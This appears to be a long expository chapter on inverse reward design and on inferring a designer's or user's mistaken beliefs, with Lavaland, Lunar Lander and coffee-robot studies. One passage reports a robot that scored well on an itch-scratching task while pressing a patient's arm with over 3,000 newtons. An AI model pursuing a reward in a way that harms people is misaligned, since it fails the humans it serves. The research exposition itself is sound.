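The method starts from the *reward design problem*, which has four parts: the intended reward, a world without rewards, a set of rewards the designer could write, and a prediction of how the agent will behave in that world under each one. The designer tries to pick the reward whose predicted behavior scores highest under the intended reward. In the inverse problem, the agent sees which reward she picked and has to infer the intended one.

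To do so, it assumes that the better the behavior a reward leads to in the test world, the more likely she is to write that reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead assumes that, given the intended reward, the written one is independent of the environment. Under that assumption, a designer who wants a dry parcel is as likely to penalize the corridor in a building where the corridor is dry as in one where it is wet.

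Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward as a list of weights, one for each feature of a path, such as the number of steps or of grass cells. Let M be the test world, and let φ(w, M) be the feature totals that the designer expects when the agent optimizes the written reward w in M. To find the value of that behavior under a candidate intended reward r, we multiply each total by its weight in r and add up the results, which gives r·φ(w, M). The likelihood given earlier then becomes

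P(w | r, M) = exp(β·r·φ(w, M)) / Z(r, M)

Z(r, M) = Σ exp(β·r·φ(w′, M))

In Alice's test world, the lava total is 0 whatever reward she writes. Rob therefore multiplies the lava weight in r by 0 in the numerator and in every term of Z, so the weight drops out. Rob learns nothing about lava from her choice and keeps its prior belief about it.

Dividing by Z compares the reward she wrote with the alternatives. Listeners make a similar comparison when they hear that "some of the apples are red" and conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. By the same logic, if Alice's test world *had* contained lava on a shortcut, the missing penalty would have been evidence that she didn't mind lava.

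Z is also the hardest part to calculate. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the agent would behave under w′, and there may be infinitely many rewards w′. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of rewards, solves the planning problem for each, and reuses the resulting feature totals for every candidate r. They found that it helps to include r itself in the sample. Optimizing r produces the behavior that scores highest under r, so including it adds the largest term, which usually dominates a sum of exponentials.

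The second approximation replaces the sum over rewards with an integral over all possible paths ξ:

Z(r, M) ≈ [∫ exp(r·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

This amounts to treating the behavior that Alice's reward produces in the test world as if she had demonstrated it β times, and then applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The more reliable the robot assumes she is as a designer, the larger β is.

### Planning for the worst lava

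Rob can know that it is uncertain about lava and still drive into it. Suppose the lava route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 10, with a reward of −1 per step. Rob thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. These average to 0, so the lava route has an expected value of −4, compared with −10 for the detour, and Rob chooses the lava route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot risk-averse. It samples possible intended rewards from its posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case value across the sample. In the example, the lava route is worth −14 in the worst case and the detour −10, so Rob takes the detour.

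Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that it took him some time to find a flaw in this rule. Adding the same constant to the value of every path leaves the likelihood unchanged, so each sampled reward may come with an arbitrary constant. Suppose the reward under which lava is worth +10 comes with a constant of −100. Under this reward, the lava route is now worth −94 and the detour −110. Both values are far below any that the pessimistic reward gives, so this reward sets the worst case for both routes, and Rob chooses the lava.

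To fix this, the designer of the method has to choose a reference point that all the sampled rewards must value equally. This choice also determines what the robot does when unsure. If the reference point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. If it is the average behavior from the test world, the robot tries to imitate that. The second option worked best in the trials, probably because the new maps resembled the test map closely enough for a similar path to exist.

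They also compared taking the worst case over a whole path with taking it separately at each step, which was much more robust. The stepwise version needs only one sampled reward that gives lava a low value, while the whole-path version needs a single reward that gives every type of terrain a low value.

### What happened in Lavaland

The main experiment took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid with a target and three types of terrain. The test map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The new maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava when it took the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design with risk-averse planning.

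In the first two conditions, the robot's sensors labeled the terrain. One condition added lava. The other gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in the test world but disagreed about lava, which one labeled as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the lava if that reward used the sensor that labeled lava as the target. With inverse reward design, the robot could infer that a reward based on the other sensor would have worked equally well in the tests, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

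In two harder conditions, the robot had no terrain labels and saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned the intended values to those labels.

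The researchers charted the results but gave no exact figures. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in the two labeled conditions and did about as well with raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had no label for lava and was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

These results support the method for dangers missing from the tests, at least on small maps where the reward is a weighted sum. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The Lavaland experiments had no human designer. The researchers described their model of the designer's errors as simple and left for future work errors with a systematic bias, which are the kind a false belief about the environment produces.

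### Asking about second-best behavior

Risk aversion lets a robot act safely while it is unsure, and asking questions can reduce its uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a shopping assistant that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in its test set, a nonstop one for $7. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight while she is doing this, so she forgets to penalize overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer that she likes the $7 flight best, but not how she feels about flying overnight.

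The assistant can find out by offering her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but by choosing the second, she shows that she would pay at least $2 more to fly by day. If there are 10 possible rewards and she never makes a mistake, asking her for the best one has only 10 possible answers. Asking her to compare pairs can reveal her full ranking, which is one of more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

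The assistant chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her goal. The subtraction stops it from asking questions she can only answer at random. Short questions also make Z easy to calculate, because it is a sum over only the few rewards on offer. A second type of question fixes most of the weights and lets her adjust one or a few with sliders.

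Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flights and on a grid with hot and cold objects. They measured *regret*, the value an agent loses compared with the best policy, in new environments. Even randomly chosen short questions led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions lowered it further. But the designers were also simulated, and their answers were generated by the same formula that the agent used to interpret them. The answers could therefore include random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by misunderstanding the test world. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the tests, such as the lava in Alice's case.

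Later work uses several test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each one. The method then multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards to find an intended reward that explains them all. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports two studies of this approach in which participants used sliders to make an agent follow a given path. The first study had 30 participants and used grids, and the second had 60 and used a simulated robot arm. In both, writing separate rewards took less time and led to less regret than writing one reward for all the environments. Participants in the first study also found separate rewards easier to use, rating them 5.49 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 2.35 for the single reward.

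*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with cautious planning. The agent collects the environments it encounters after release into batches and asks the designer about each one. Once it has encountered lava, the next batch includes lava, and the designer can say what she thinks of it. Shi and Knox (2026) proposed a related procedure that uses preference questions to narrow down the set of acceptable weights.

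### Which world belongs in the formula

The M in the formula can mean either the world in which the designer tested the reward or the world she had in mind when she judged the behavior. Hadfield-Menell described both readings in the interview. Engineers might test a household robot in a warehouse full of mock living rooms, in which case they can tell the robot about the warehouse. Or M may be the designer's mental picture of the world, which the robot has to estimate.

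The two readings agree for Alice because neither her test world nor her picture of it contained lava. Her problem was an *unforeseen* situation. Now suppose her test world did contain lava. She watched Rob cross it, saw that the robot arrived sooner, and concluded that lava was harmless. She never inspected Rob's bearings, which the heat was ruining. In this case, she left lava out of the reward because she *misunderstood* the situation.

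Suppose a quick arrival is worth 3 to her, ruined bearings are worth −6, and the detour is worth 0. Rob knows that lava ruins bearings. It thinks she is equally likely to want both a quick arrival and sound bearings or to care only about speed. She could have written a reward that penalized lava, which would have sent Rob around it, or one that left lava out.

Under the matched-model assumption, Rob reasons that a designer who cared about the bearings would have expected −3 from leaving lava out, and so would rarely have done it. With β set to 1, Rob is 95 percent sure that its designer doesn't mind ruined bearings, as sure as the delivery robot was that its designer wanted the corridor clear. If Rob assumes she is more reliable and sets β to 3, its confidence rises to 99.99 percent.

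Risk aversion can't correct this. When lava was unforeseen, Rob's posterior still included rewards that rated lava badly, and Rob took them into account by planning for the worst case. Here the correct goal has almost no posterior probability. With β = 3, a sample of 100 intended rewards has only about a 1 percent chance of including it, so Rob's worst-case planning almost always leaves it out.

The repair is the joint inference described earlier, with the designer's model m in place of the test world M:

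P(r | w) ∝ P(r) · Σ P(m) · exp(β·r·φ(w, m)) / Z(r, m)

The sum runs over m, and this version assumes that her beliefs don't depend on her goal. The feature totals now describe what she thought Rob did. Z also has to change, because she judged the alternatives by her own model too. Each model has its own Z, so the division has to happen inside the sum. If Rob assigns a 50% chance to her having misread the lava, the probability that she cares about the bearings becomes 0.34 when β is 1 and 0.33 when β is 3. This version still needs a single reward that expresses her wishes in both models, and Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there may not be one.

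Once the correct goal is back in the posterior, risk aversion helps again, but only with a suitable reference point. If Rob measures each route against staying where it is, the worst case for crossing is that the designer cares about the bearings, so Rob takes the detour. The reference point that worked best in Lavaland was the behavior from the test world, which here means crossing the lava and ruining the bearings. Relative to that, crossing scores 0 under both goals and the detour scores −3 if she cares only about speed, so Rob crosses. Rob should instead use the behavior she *believed* she saw, a quick arrival with undamaged bearings. Crossing then scores −6 in the worst case and the detour −3, so Rob goes around.

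Asking more questions can make the original error worse. If Rob assumes that the designer understands lava, and she chooses a lava-crossing reward over a detour three times, the probability that she cares about the bearings falls to about 0.01 percent. Multiplying the likelihoods treats her three answers as separate evidence, even though the same false belief produced them all. Rob should calculate the probability of all three answers together under each possible belief, then average over the beliefs. The probability that she cares about the bearings then stays at about a third, however many times she gives the same answer.

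Testing corrects many false beliefs. If the designer of the delivery robot had watched it cross the yard, she would have seen the parcel get wet. The mistakes that survive testing are more likely to concern things she can't see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) offers some evidence from systems in which language models write and revise rewards. Two of its authors watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether they had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for patient-care robots and 0.26 for humanoid robots. In the last two groups, success often depended on quantities that are hard to judge from a video, such as speed or the force of a touch. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough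 to cause severe pain.

With only two raters, these correlations are rough, but they suggest how an agent might set P(m). An agent that knows the designer judged its behavior from video can assume she was right about its route, and allow for a much greater chance that she was wrong about force, heat or wear.

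## The lunar lander and the coffee robot: learning a user's wrong model of a machine

An agent can use what its designer was able to see to guess what she got wrong, but it can learn more by watching her operate the machine. A driver who keeps overshooting a parking space is still trying to park in it, and the way she steers and brakes indicates how she thinks the vehicle responds.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a way to estimate such beliefs. They start from the observation that people's intuitive physics is often systematically wrong. For example, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how a thrown object will move. Someone who makes this mistake may choose actions that work badly in reality but would be nearly optimal if the world worked as she thinks.

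The user first attempts tasks whose reward the researchers already know, and the algorithm estimates her beliefs about the dynamics from her actions. It then uses those beliefs to interpret what she does when her goal is unknown.

### Finding the physics that make sense of her actions

A program ordinarily learns dynamics by recording what follows each action. If a user presses "left" and the robot moves down, the program correctly learns that "left" moves the robot down, even though she expected something else. The record omits her expectation but shows when she pressed each button. If she presses "left" whenever the target is to the left, she probably believes that the button moves the robot left.

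Three equations connect her beliefs to her actions:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value she expects from doing so. T(s′|s, a) is the probability she assigns to the action leading to state s′, R is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value she expects from s′ onwards. Reddy and colleagues take R from the task and search for T. This reverses standard inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for R using the real world's T.

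The algorithm adjusts its estimates of Q and T together to minimize

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2)·Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum is small if the estimated Q makes her recorded actions probable. In the second sum, δ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q, and ρ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, Q could fit any behavior and would give no information about her beliefs.

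Economists use known rewards in the same way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. We can safely assume that a server wants to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could estimate how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

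Knowing the reward for one task is not enough to identify a user's model of a robot. Suppose she steers the robot towards a single target. Her actions make sense if she believes that each button moves it one step, but also if she believes that every button she pressed would take it straight to the target. A second target in a different place rules out the second explanation, because the same button cannot take the robot straight to both.

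In a grid of 49 cells with four buttons, a policy consists of 147 independent probabilities, three for each cell. A complete set of beliefs about the dynamics has 9,408, because each of the 196 combinations of cell and button could lead to any of the 49 cells, which takes 48 independent probabilities to describe. Each new task adds at most 147 probabilities, so even 49 tasks would supply only 7,203. Rawat and Rust use a similar count to explain why behavior alone cannot determine both a person's rewards and her beliefs.

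Reddy and colleagues therefore also tried restricting what the user could believe. They assumed that she expects each button to do something that *some* button really does:

T(s′|s, a) = Σ T_real(s′|s, a*)·f(a*|s, a)

T_real is the true model, and f(a*|s, a) is the probability that, when she presses a in state s, she intends the effect that a* really has. This assumption rules out teleporting to the target, since no button does that. In the grid it also reduces the number of unknowns from 9,408 to 588, which is as many probabilities as four tasks supply. These counts are only a rough guide to how much the assumption helps.

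### What the simulated users believed

The first tests used a 7-by-7 grid and two simulated users who had the buttons mixed up, one in the same way everywhere and the other in ways that varied from cell to cell. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each task. Its estimates of the users' beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and were more accurate for the user with the consistent confusion. The assumption about intended actions helped with that user but had mixed effects with the other.

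In another simulation, a user steered a moving point towards a target as if there were no inertia. She believed that the arrow keys set the point's velocity, when they actually changed it. She kept overshooting and either circled the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred from these failures that she mistakenly expected each key press to move the point directly and the point to stop when she released the key.

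Reddy and colleagues then tested whether knowing a user's beliefs helps to infer her goals. They returned to the grid and the user with the consistent confusion, and applied a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to her demonstrations. The algorithm failed to learn her reward when they ran it on the assumption that she knew what the buttons did, but learned it accurately when they gave it the beliefs estimated in the first stage. They measured success by optimizing a new policy for the learned reward and adding up the true reward that it collected.

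The second version had more information in this comparison, because it had data from the user's earlier attempts at tasks with known goals. In the reviews that the NeurIPS 2018 conference published alongside the paper, one reviewer called the comparison unfair because the two approaches rest on very different assumptions. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a method that estimates rewards and beliefs together, which the published paper includes. That method did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known tasks. The result is good evidence that the known tasks matter, but weaker evidence about what an agent could do without them.

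The same reviewer asked what would happen if the user's beliefs were only slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studied this with simulated people who underestimated how often their actions would go wrong. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in their beliefs, but it depended more closely on how much the false beliefs changed their behavior. Ignoring a false belief therefore does little harm to the inference if the belief hardly affects what the person does.

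### From the button she pressed to the effect she wanted

An assistant that knows what a user expects from each button can help her without knowing her final goal. It treats the state she expects to reach next as her immediate intention, then looks for the real action that comes closest to producing it. If h is the action she chose, the assistant picks the action a that minimizes

Σ T(s′|s, h)·log[T(s′|s, h) / T_real(s′|s, a)]

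This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much the outcomes that a would actually produce differ from those she expects from h. It is zero when the two are identical.

Suppose a user presses "forward" on a remote-controlled robot and expects it to advance with probability 0.9 and otherwise stay put. On the thick carpet ahead, "forward" works only half the time, while "boost" works with probability 0.8. The divergence between the expected and actual outcomes is 0.37 for "forward" and 0.04 for "boost", so the assistant chooses "boost".

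If the assistant can reproduce every effect the user expects, the machine behaves exactly like the one she has in mind. Her plan was nearly optimal for that machine, so it now succeeds, and the assistant doesn't need to know her reward function. But the real machine may be unable to produce some of those effects. A pilot who imagines weak gravity may wait too long before braking. If the real engine is too weak to give her the deceleration she expects, choosing the closest available effect will not prevent a crash. An assistant that knew she wanted to land safely could have braked earlier.

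### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested whether real people behave like the simulated ones by asking 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the algorithm nine tasks with known rewards. Participants practiced for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favor either condition.

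The researchers could not write down the game's physics as a formula, so they drew 100 random settings of seven parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and had the algorithm estimate how well each setting explained the participants' unassisted play. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, with weaker forces and more gradual movement, so they often hit the ground.

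With assistance, participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that could be due to chance. So although the assistant was replacing their actions, participants didn't feel overruled.

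The improvement is convincing, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm estimated participants' beliefs correctly. The researchers could check its estimates for simulated users but not for human players, whose true beliefs nobody knows. They argue that the estimate must be fairly accurate because the assistance based on it worked. But assistance can work for other reasons. The assisted craft moved 30 percent more slowly on average, which would help almost anyone. *FlashBack* (2025) outperforms earlier methods in the same game by moving each of the user's actions towards what an expert would do, without estimating her beliefs or predicting her goal.

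Slow reactions could also explain the participants' play. One NeurIPS reviewer suggested that a user who knows the dynamics may still act badly because she can't pick the right action in time. A player who reacts late to a fast game looks much like one who believes the game is slow. Participants performed only 18 actions per minute without assistance, compared with 84 with it, and even without it they leaned towards agreeing that they intuitively understood the game's physics (4.58 out of 7). Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

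The assistant in the game makes the same correction whether a user's error comes from slow reactions or a false belief about gravity, so the cause hardly matters there. It matters more when an agent has to interpret a written reward. A designer at her desk has time to think, so slow reactions would not affect the reward she writes, but a false belief about gravity would.

The study also gives little evidence about individual differences. The researchers assisted each participant using a model fitted to the pooled play of earlier participants, and when they later fitted a model to that participant's own play, they got the same one. The participants may have shared a misconception, or the method may have been too coarse to detect differences between them. The experiment did not test whether the estimated beliefs help to infer a human's reward. A second reviewer suggested testing this with a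 different objective in the same game, such as hovering, but the published experiments with people cover only assistance.

### Ratings from someone who has the controls backwards

The lander method requires people who can operate the machine and are willing to attempt several known tasks, but many users will only watch a robot and rate what it does. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate both a person's reward and beliefs from these ratings, without knowing either in advance.

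They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. A user who doesn't know about this weakness gives the robot a low rating, but she would have rated it highly if she had known. An algorithm that assumes she knows may conclude that she dislikes sensible cleaning.

Gong and Zhang assume that the rater imagines how the robot ought to behave, given what she wants and what she thinks its actions do. Her reward for a state is a weighted sum of the state's features, w·Φ(s). Her beliefs Θ contain a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. Together, w and Θ determine a policy π that gives better actions higher probability. If the robot takes actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, her expected rating is

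γ_max·[π(a₁|s₁)·π(a₂|s₂)·…·π(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n)

where γ_max is the highest possible rating. The actual rating varies around this value according to a normal distribution. Taking the nth root keeps long sequences from scoring badly merely because they contain more steps. On a five-point scale, a robot that takes three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would get about 2.1, while one whose actions all had a probability of 0.9 would get 4.5.

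This formula measures how closely the robot followed the rater's plan, not how well things turned out. If two actions are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so a robot facing such a choice at every step could never get more than half the maximum score, however well it performed. Lang and Forré instead base the rating on outcomes. In one version of their model, the rater considers every course of events that could have produced what she saw and weights the reward for each by how likely she thinks it is. It is an empirical question which formula better matches how people rate robots, and an algorithm that uses the wrong one may infer that a rater has an odd belief when she only has an odd way of rating.

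The algorithm begins with a prior for each unknown. The reward weights w have a normal distribution with mean μ and a fixed spread. The beliefs about where each action leads from each state have a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Its parameters act like counts of imaginary observations. With parameters of 8, 1 and 1 for three possible next states, the average belief is 80, 10 and 10 percent. Multiplying all three by ten keeps the average but makes departures from it less likely.

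Calculating the exact posterior, meaning the probability of every combination of w and Θ given the ratings, is too hard. Gong and Zhang therefore use *variational inference*, which picks a simpler family of distributions and searches for the member that comes closest to the posterior. Theirs is

q(w, Θ) = q(w|μ)·q(Θ|A)

where A holds all the Dirichlet parameters. The search maximizes

E_q[log p(ratings, behavior, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

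Here E_q is the average over values of w and Θ drawn from q. The first term favors values that are plausible under the priors and predict the ratings well. The second keeps q from becoming narrower than the evidence supports. In each round, the algorithm draws samples of w and Θ, works out how a person with those goals and beliefs would expect the robot to behave, and predicts her ratings. It then shifts μ and A towards the samples that did best.

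Because q is a product, the simpler family treats the person's goals and beliefs as independent once the ratings are known, but they rarely are. In the delivery robot example, the probability that the designer wants a dry parcel was 0.34 after the corridor penalty, and so was the probability that she is well informed. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.12 that both are true. The correct figure is below 0.02, because a well-informed designer who wants a dry parcel would hardly ever have written that penalty. An agent that needs to know which beliefs go with which goals could not get this information from q.

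### Recovering a reward from reversed controls

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on simulated raters in a 7-by-7 grid, with a good location in one corner and a bad one in another. One rater confused "up" with "down", and the other mixed up all four directions. The researchers compared the full method with a version that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct (the matched-model assumption). They also ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that makes the same assumption, and an adapted version of the earlier joint method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016).

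The table shows the distance between the estimated and true values, where 0 would be perfect.

| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's full method | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Adapted version of Herman and colleagues' method | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
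| Gong and Zhang's method with beliefs held at the truth | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

A reward error of 12.17 is a root mean square error of about 1.7 per cell over the 49 cells, and 26.72 is about 3.8. The good and bad locations had weights of 5 and −5. Even the full method recovered the size of the rewards only roughly, but it got their pattern right. The two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned nearly the opposite of what she wanted. If she wants the robot at the top and wrongly thinks "down" will take it there, she rates pressing "down" highly, and an algorithm that assumes she knows the controls infers that she wants the robot at the bottom.

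The full method's success is surprising because the wrong explanation also fits well. Someone who wants the robot at the top but mistakenly thinks the controls are reversed prefers "down" in every cell of a column, and so does someone who wants it at the bottom and understands the controls. Their preferences are identical in the middle cell and differ only in strength elsewhere. The first person prefers "down" most strongly when the robot is near the top, and the second when it is near the bottom.

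The algorithm could detect such small differences because the simulated ratings were generated with the same formula it used to interpret them. Real people may rate slightly differently, which could easily hide these differences. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of reward and beliefs may explain the same ratings, and that their method relies on its priors to choose between them. However, they argue that a well-known impossibility proof does not apply to their setting.

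### Two robots, one umbrella

Gong and Zhang's study with people used a robot that brings coffee from a cafe to an office. If it rains, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but then it is more likely to spill the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. In the researchers' model, the humanoid was less likely to spill. They recruited 20 people online for each robot and kept 12 responses per robot after removing people who answered too quickly or failed an attention check.

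Before seeing the robot in action, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. The first was how much more likely they thought the robot was to spill coffee while using an umbrella. The humanoid group averaged 3.58 and the wheeled group 2.92 (p = 0.047), the reverse of the true difference in the model. The second was how much they cared about the robot getting wet. The humanoid group averaged 3.67 and the wheeled group 2.83 (p = 0.027). Participants then rated seven demonstrations.

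From these ratings, the full method inferred that the humanoid group thought spills were more likely and cared more about keeping the robot dry. Both inferences match the survey answers. The version that assumed participants knew the true chance of a spill inferred that the *wheeled* group cared more about keeping the robot dry.

This is encouraging, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of false beliefs. The robot's appearance changed what participants said they wanted as well as what they believed, so the groups would probably have rated the demonstrations differently even if everyone had known the true chance of a spill. To test this more cleanly, a later randomized trial was designed to change only people's beliefs.

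The test of accuracy was also weak. The researchers checked only whether the inferred rewards matched the direction of two survey answers, one about preferences and one about beliefs, so random guessing would get both right one time in four. With 12 people per group and p-values close to the usual threshold of 0.05, the survey differences are themselves uncertain. Each group saw only one robot, so the study did not test whether any one person would rank the two wrongly. The study shows that a robot's looks can affect people's expectations and that the choice of method can reverse the conclusion about what they want, but it gives much less reason to trust the specific rewards the full method inferred.

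Gong and Zhang also consider what a robot should do once it finds that a person has a false belief. It could tell her, or it could act as she expects whenever that is feasible, even if another action would serve her goal better. For example, a humanoid that rarely spills could explain this and take the umbrella, or it could leave the umbrella behind and get wet to avoid surprising her. An agent that uses her beliefs only to interpret her wishes would act on the facts and take the umbrella, whether or not it could persuade her.

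### What each method has to be given

Herman and colleagues had already set out the general problem in 2016. They separated a person's reward, her beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics, and gave each its own parameters. For a series of states and actions, the logarithm of the probability of the record is, apart from a term for the starting state,

Σ [log π(a|s; reward, believed dynamics) + log P(s′|s, a; real dynamics)]

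A demonstrator chooses actions according to her beliefs about the environment, but its true dynamics determine the results. Herman and colleagues suggested that studying this difference might produce policies that outperform hers. In their experiments, however, they assumed that she knew the true dynamics. Her choices then provide extra information about the environment, which they wanted to use to learn from fewer demonstrations. For example, if she avoids a shortcut through a forest, the algorithm can infer that moving through the forest is unreliable, even if no demonstration goes through it.

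The three methods make different demands.

| | Herman and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues | Gong and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person provides | Demonstrations | Demonstrations of several tasks | Ratings |
| Her goal | Estimated | Known for the training tasks | Estimated |
| Her beliefs | Set equal to the real dynamics in the experiments | Estimated | Estimated |
| The real dynamics | Estimated | Known or learned separately | Known |
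| How the method narrows down the explanations | It assumes correct beliefs | Known goals, several tasks and sometimes an assumption about intended actions | Priors on rewards and beliefs |

Of these, known goals are the most reliable source of information about beliefs, but an agent given a written reward may not have them. Suppose someone once asked the delivery robot's designer to choose the drier route for a parcel, and she picked the yard. With the probabilities used before, this raises the chance that she is mistaken from 0.50 to 0.95. From this one choice, the robot learns almost everything it needs to know about her belief, but it still can't be sure what she wanted from the penalty.

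Without known goals, a method has to assume something about how accurate people are. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this assumption into an adjustable number. They give each possible set of beliefs a prior probability proportional to

exp(λ·Σ log P̂(s′|s, a))

where P̂ is the probability that the person would have given to each transition that actually occurred. If λ is zero, any beliefs are equally plausible. As λ grows, the method comes closer to assuming that she understands the dynamics wherever there is data. Some such assumption is necessary because high hopes and strong desires can look the same, as they did in Harold's walk to the library.

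Wei and colleagues' method outperformed others on simulated robots, and the learned policies were most robust when λ was high. But their demonstrators were experts, and for a designer who may be badly wrong, a high λ would bring back the matched-model assumption.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a more selective assumption used by economists. An, Hu and Xiao identify people's beliefs by assuming they are right about just one of the relevant variables. An agent might similarly assume that its designer is right about distances and leave open whether she is right about heat. The same survey describes Aguirregabiria and Magesan's study of how many restaurants McDonald's and Burger King opened in the UK. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they assumed that its beliefs were correct, they substantially underestimated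 the effect of competition.

All these methods treat a person's beliefs as fixed while she acts, but someone who steers a robot badly usually notices. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates how a user's beliefs change with each new observation. A robot can then predict what the user will learn from its movements and choose movements that teach her faster. In a study with a real robot arm, this helped participants get better at controlling the arm. A designer's beliefs can change too, so an agent interpreting a written reward needs to consider what the designer believed when she wrote it, even if she has since learned better.

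*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an observer can learn about an agent's model of the world from its actions. Since several models usually fit, it examines which actions remain possible in a new situation under all of them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the opposite error, in which the person's preferences are sound but the learning algorithm uses a wrong model of the environment's dynamics. This error also distorts the learned reward, so an agent that finds its model disagrees with its designer's should not assume that the designer is mistaken.

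*RENEW* (2026) uses people's beliefs to correct the machine. It describes an agent whose model of a maze lets it pass through walls. A person asked to choose between two paths may prefer the one through the wall because it is shorter, but she will reject it if asked which is more realistic. The method uses answers about realism to repair the agent's model. This works as long as people's physical intuitions are sound. That is a safe assumption about walls, but the research on inertia shows that it is a poor one about how things keep moving.

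## The slippery-ground trial: do mistaken beliefs change feedback?

A method that infers a person's beliefs from her ratings assumes that those beliefs affected the ratings. Gong and Zhang's coffee-robot study could not isolate that effect. Shaheen and colleagues, including Zhang, later ran a randomized trial with 211 people. All participants had the same goal, but the researchers varied what they told them about the ground.

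### Elfie and the cookie

Participants planned routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles and reach a cookie without falling into a hole. On stable ground, Elfie can walk safely beside the holes, so the best route is short. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole from a tile next to it.

To calculate the best routes, the researchers used a reward of −1 per step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a fall, and discounted later rewards by 10 percent per step. With that discount, walking forever loses only 10 points, while stepping next to a hole on slippery ground loses about 33 on average. The best route on slippery ground therefore avoids the edges wherever possible, however long the detour. The researchers chose 20 maps on which the two best routes share their first three steps and then diverge.

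In the first stage of the trial, participants saw pictures of two landscapes, one with dry yellow grass and one with ice and snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one landscape. Participants looked at two planned routes, one beside the holes and one well away from them, and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on each. They also drew a route of their own. The ratings and drawings recorded what participants believed and how they planned before the main manipulation.

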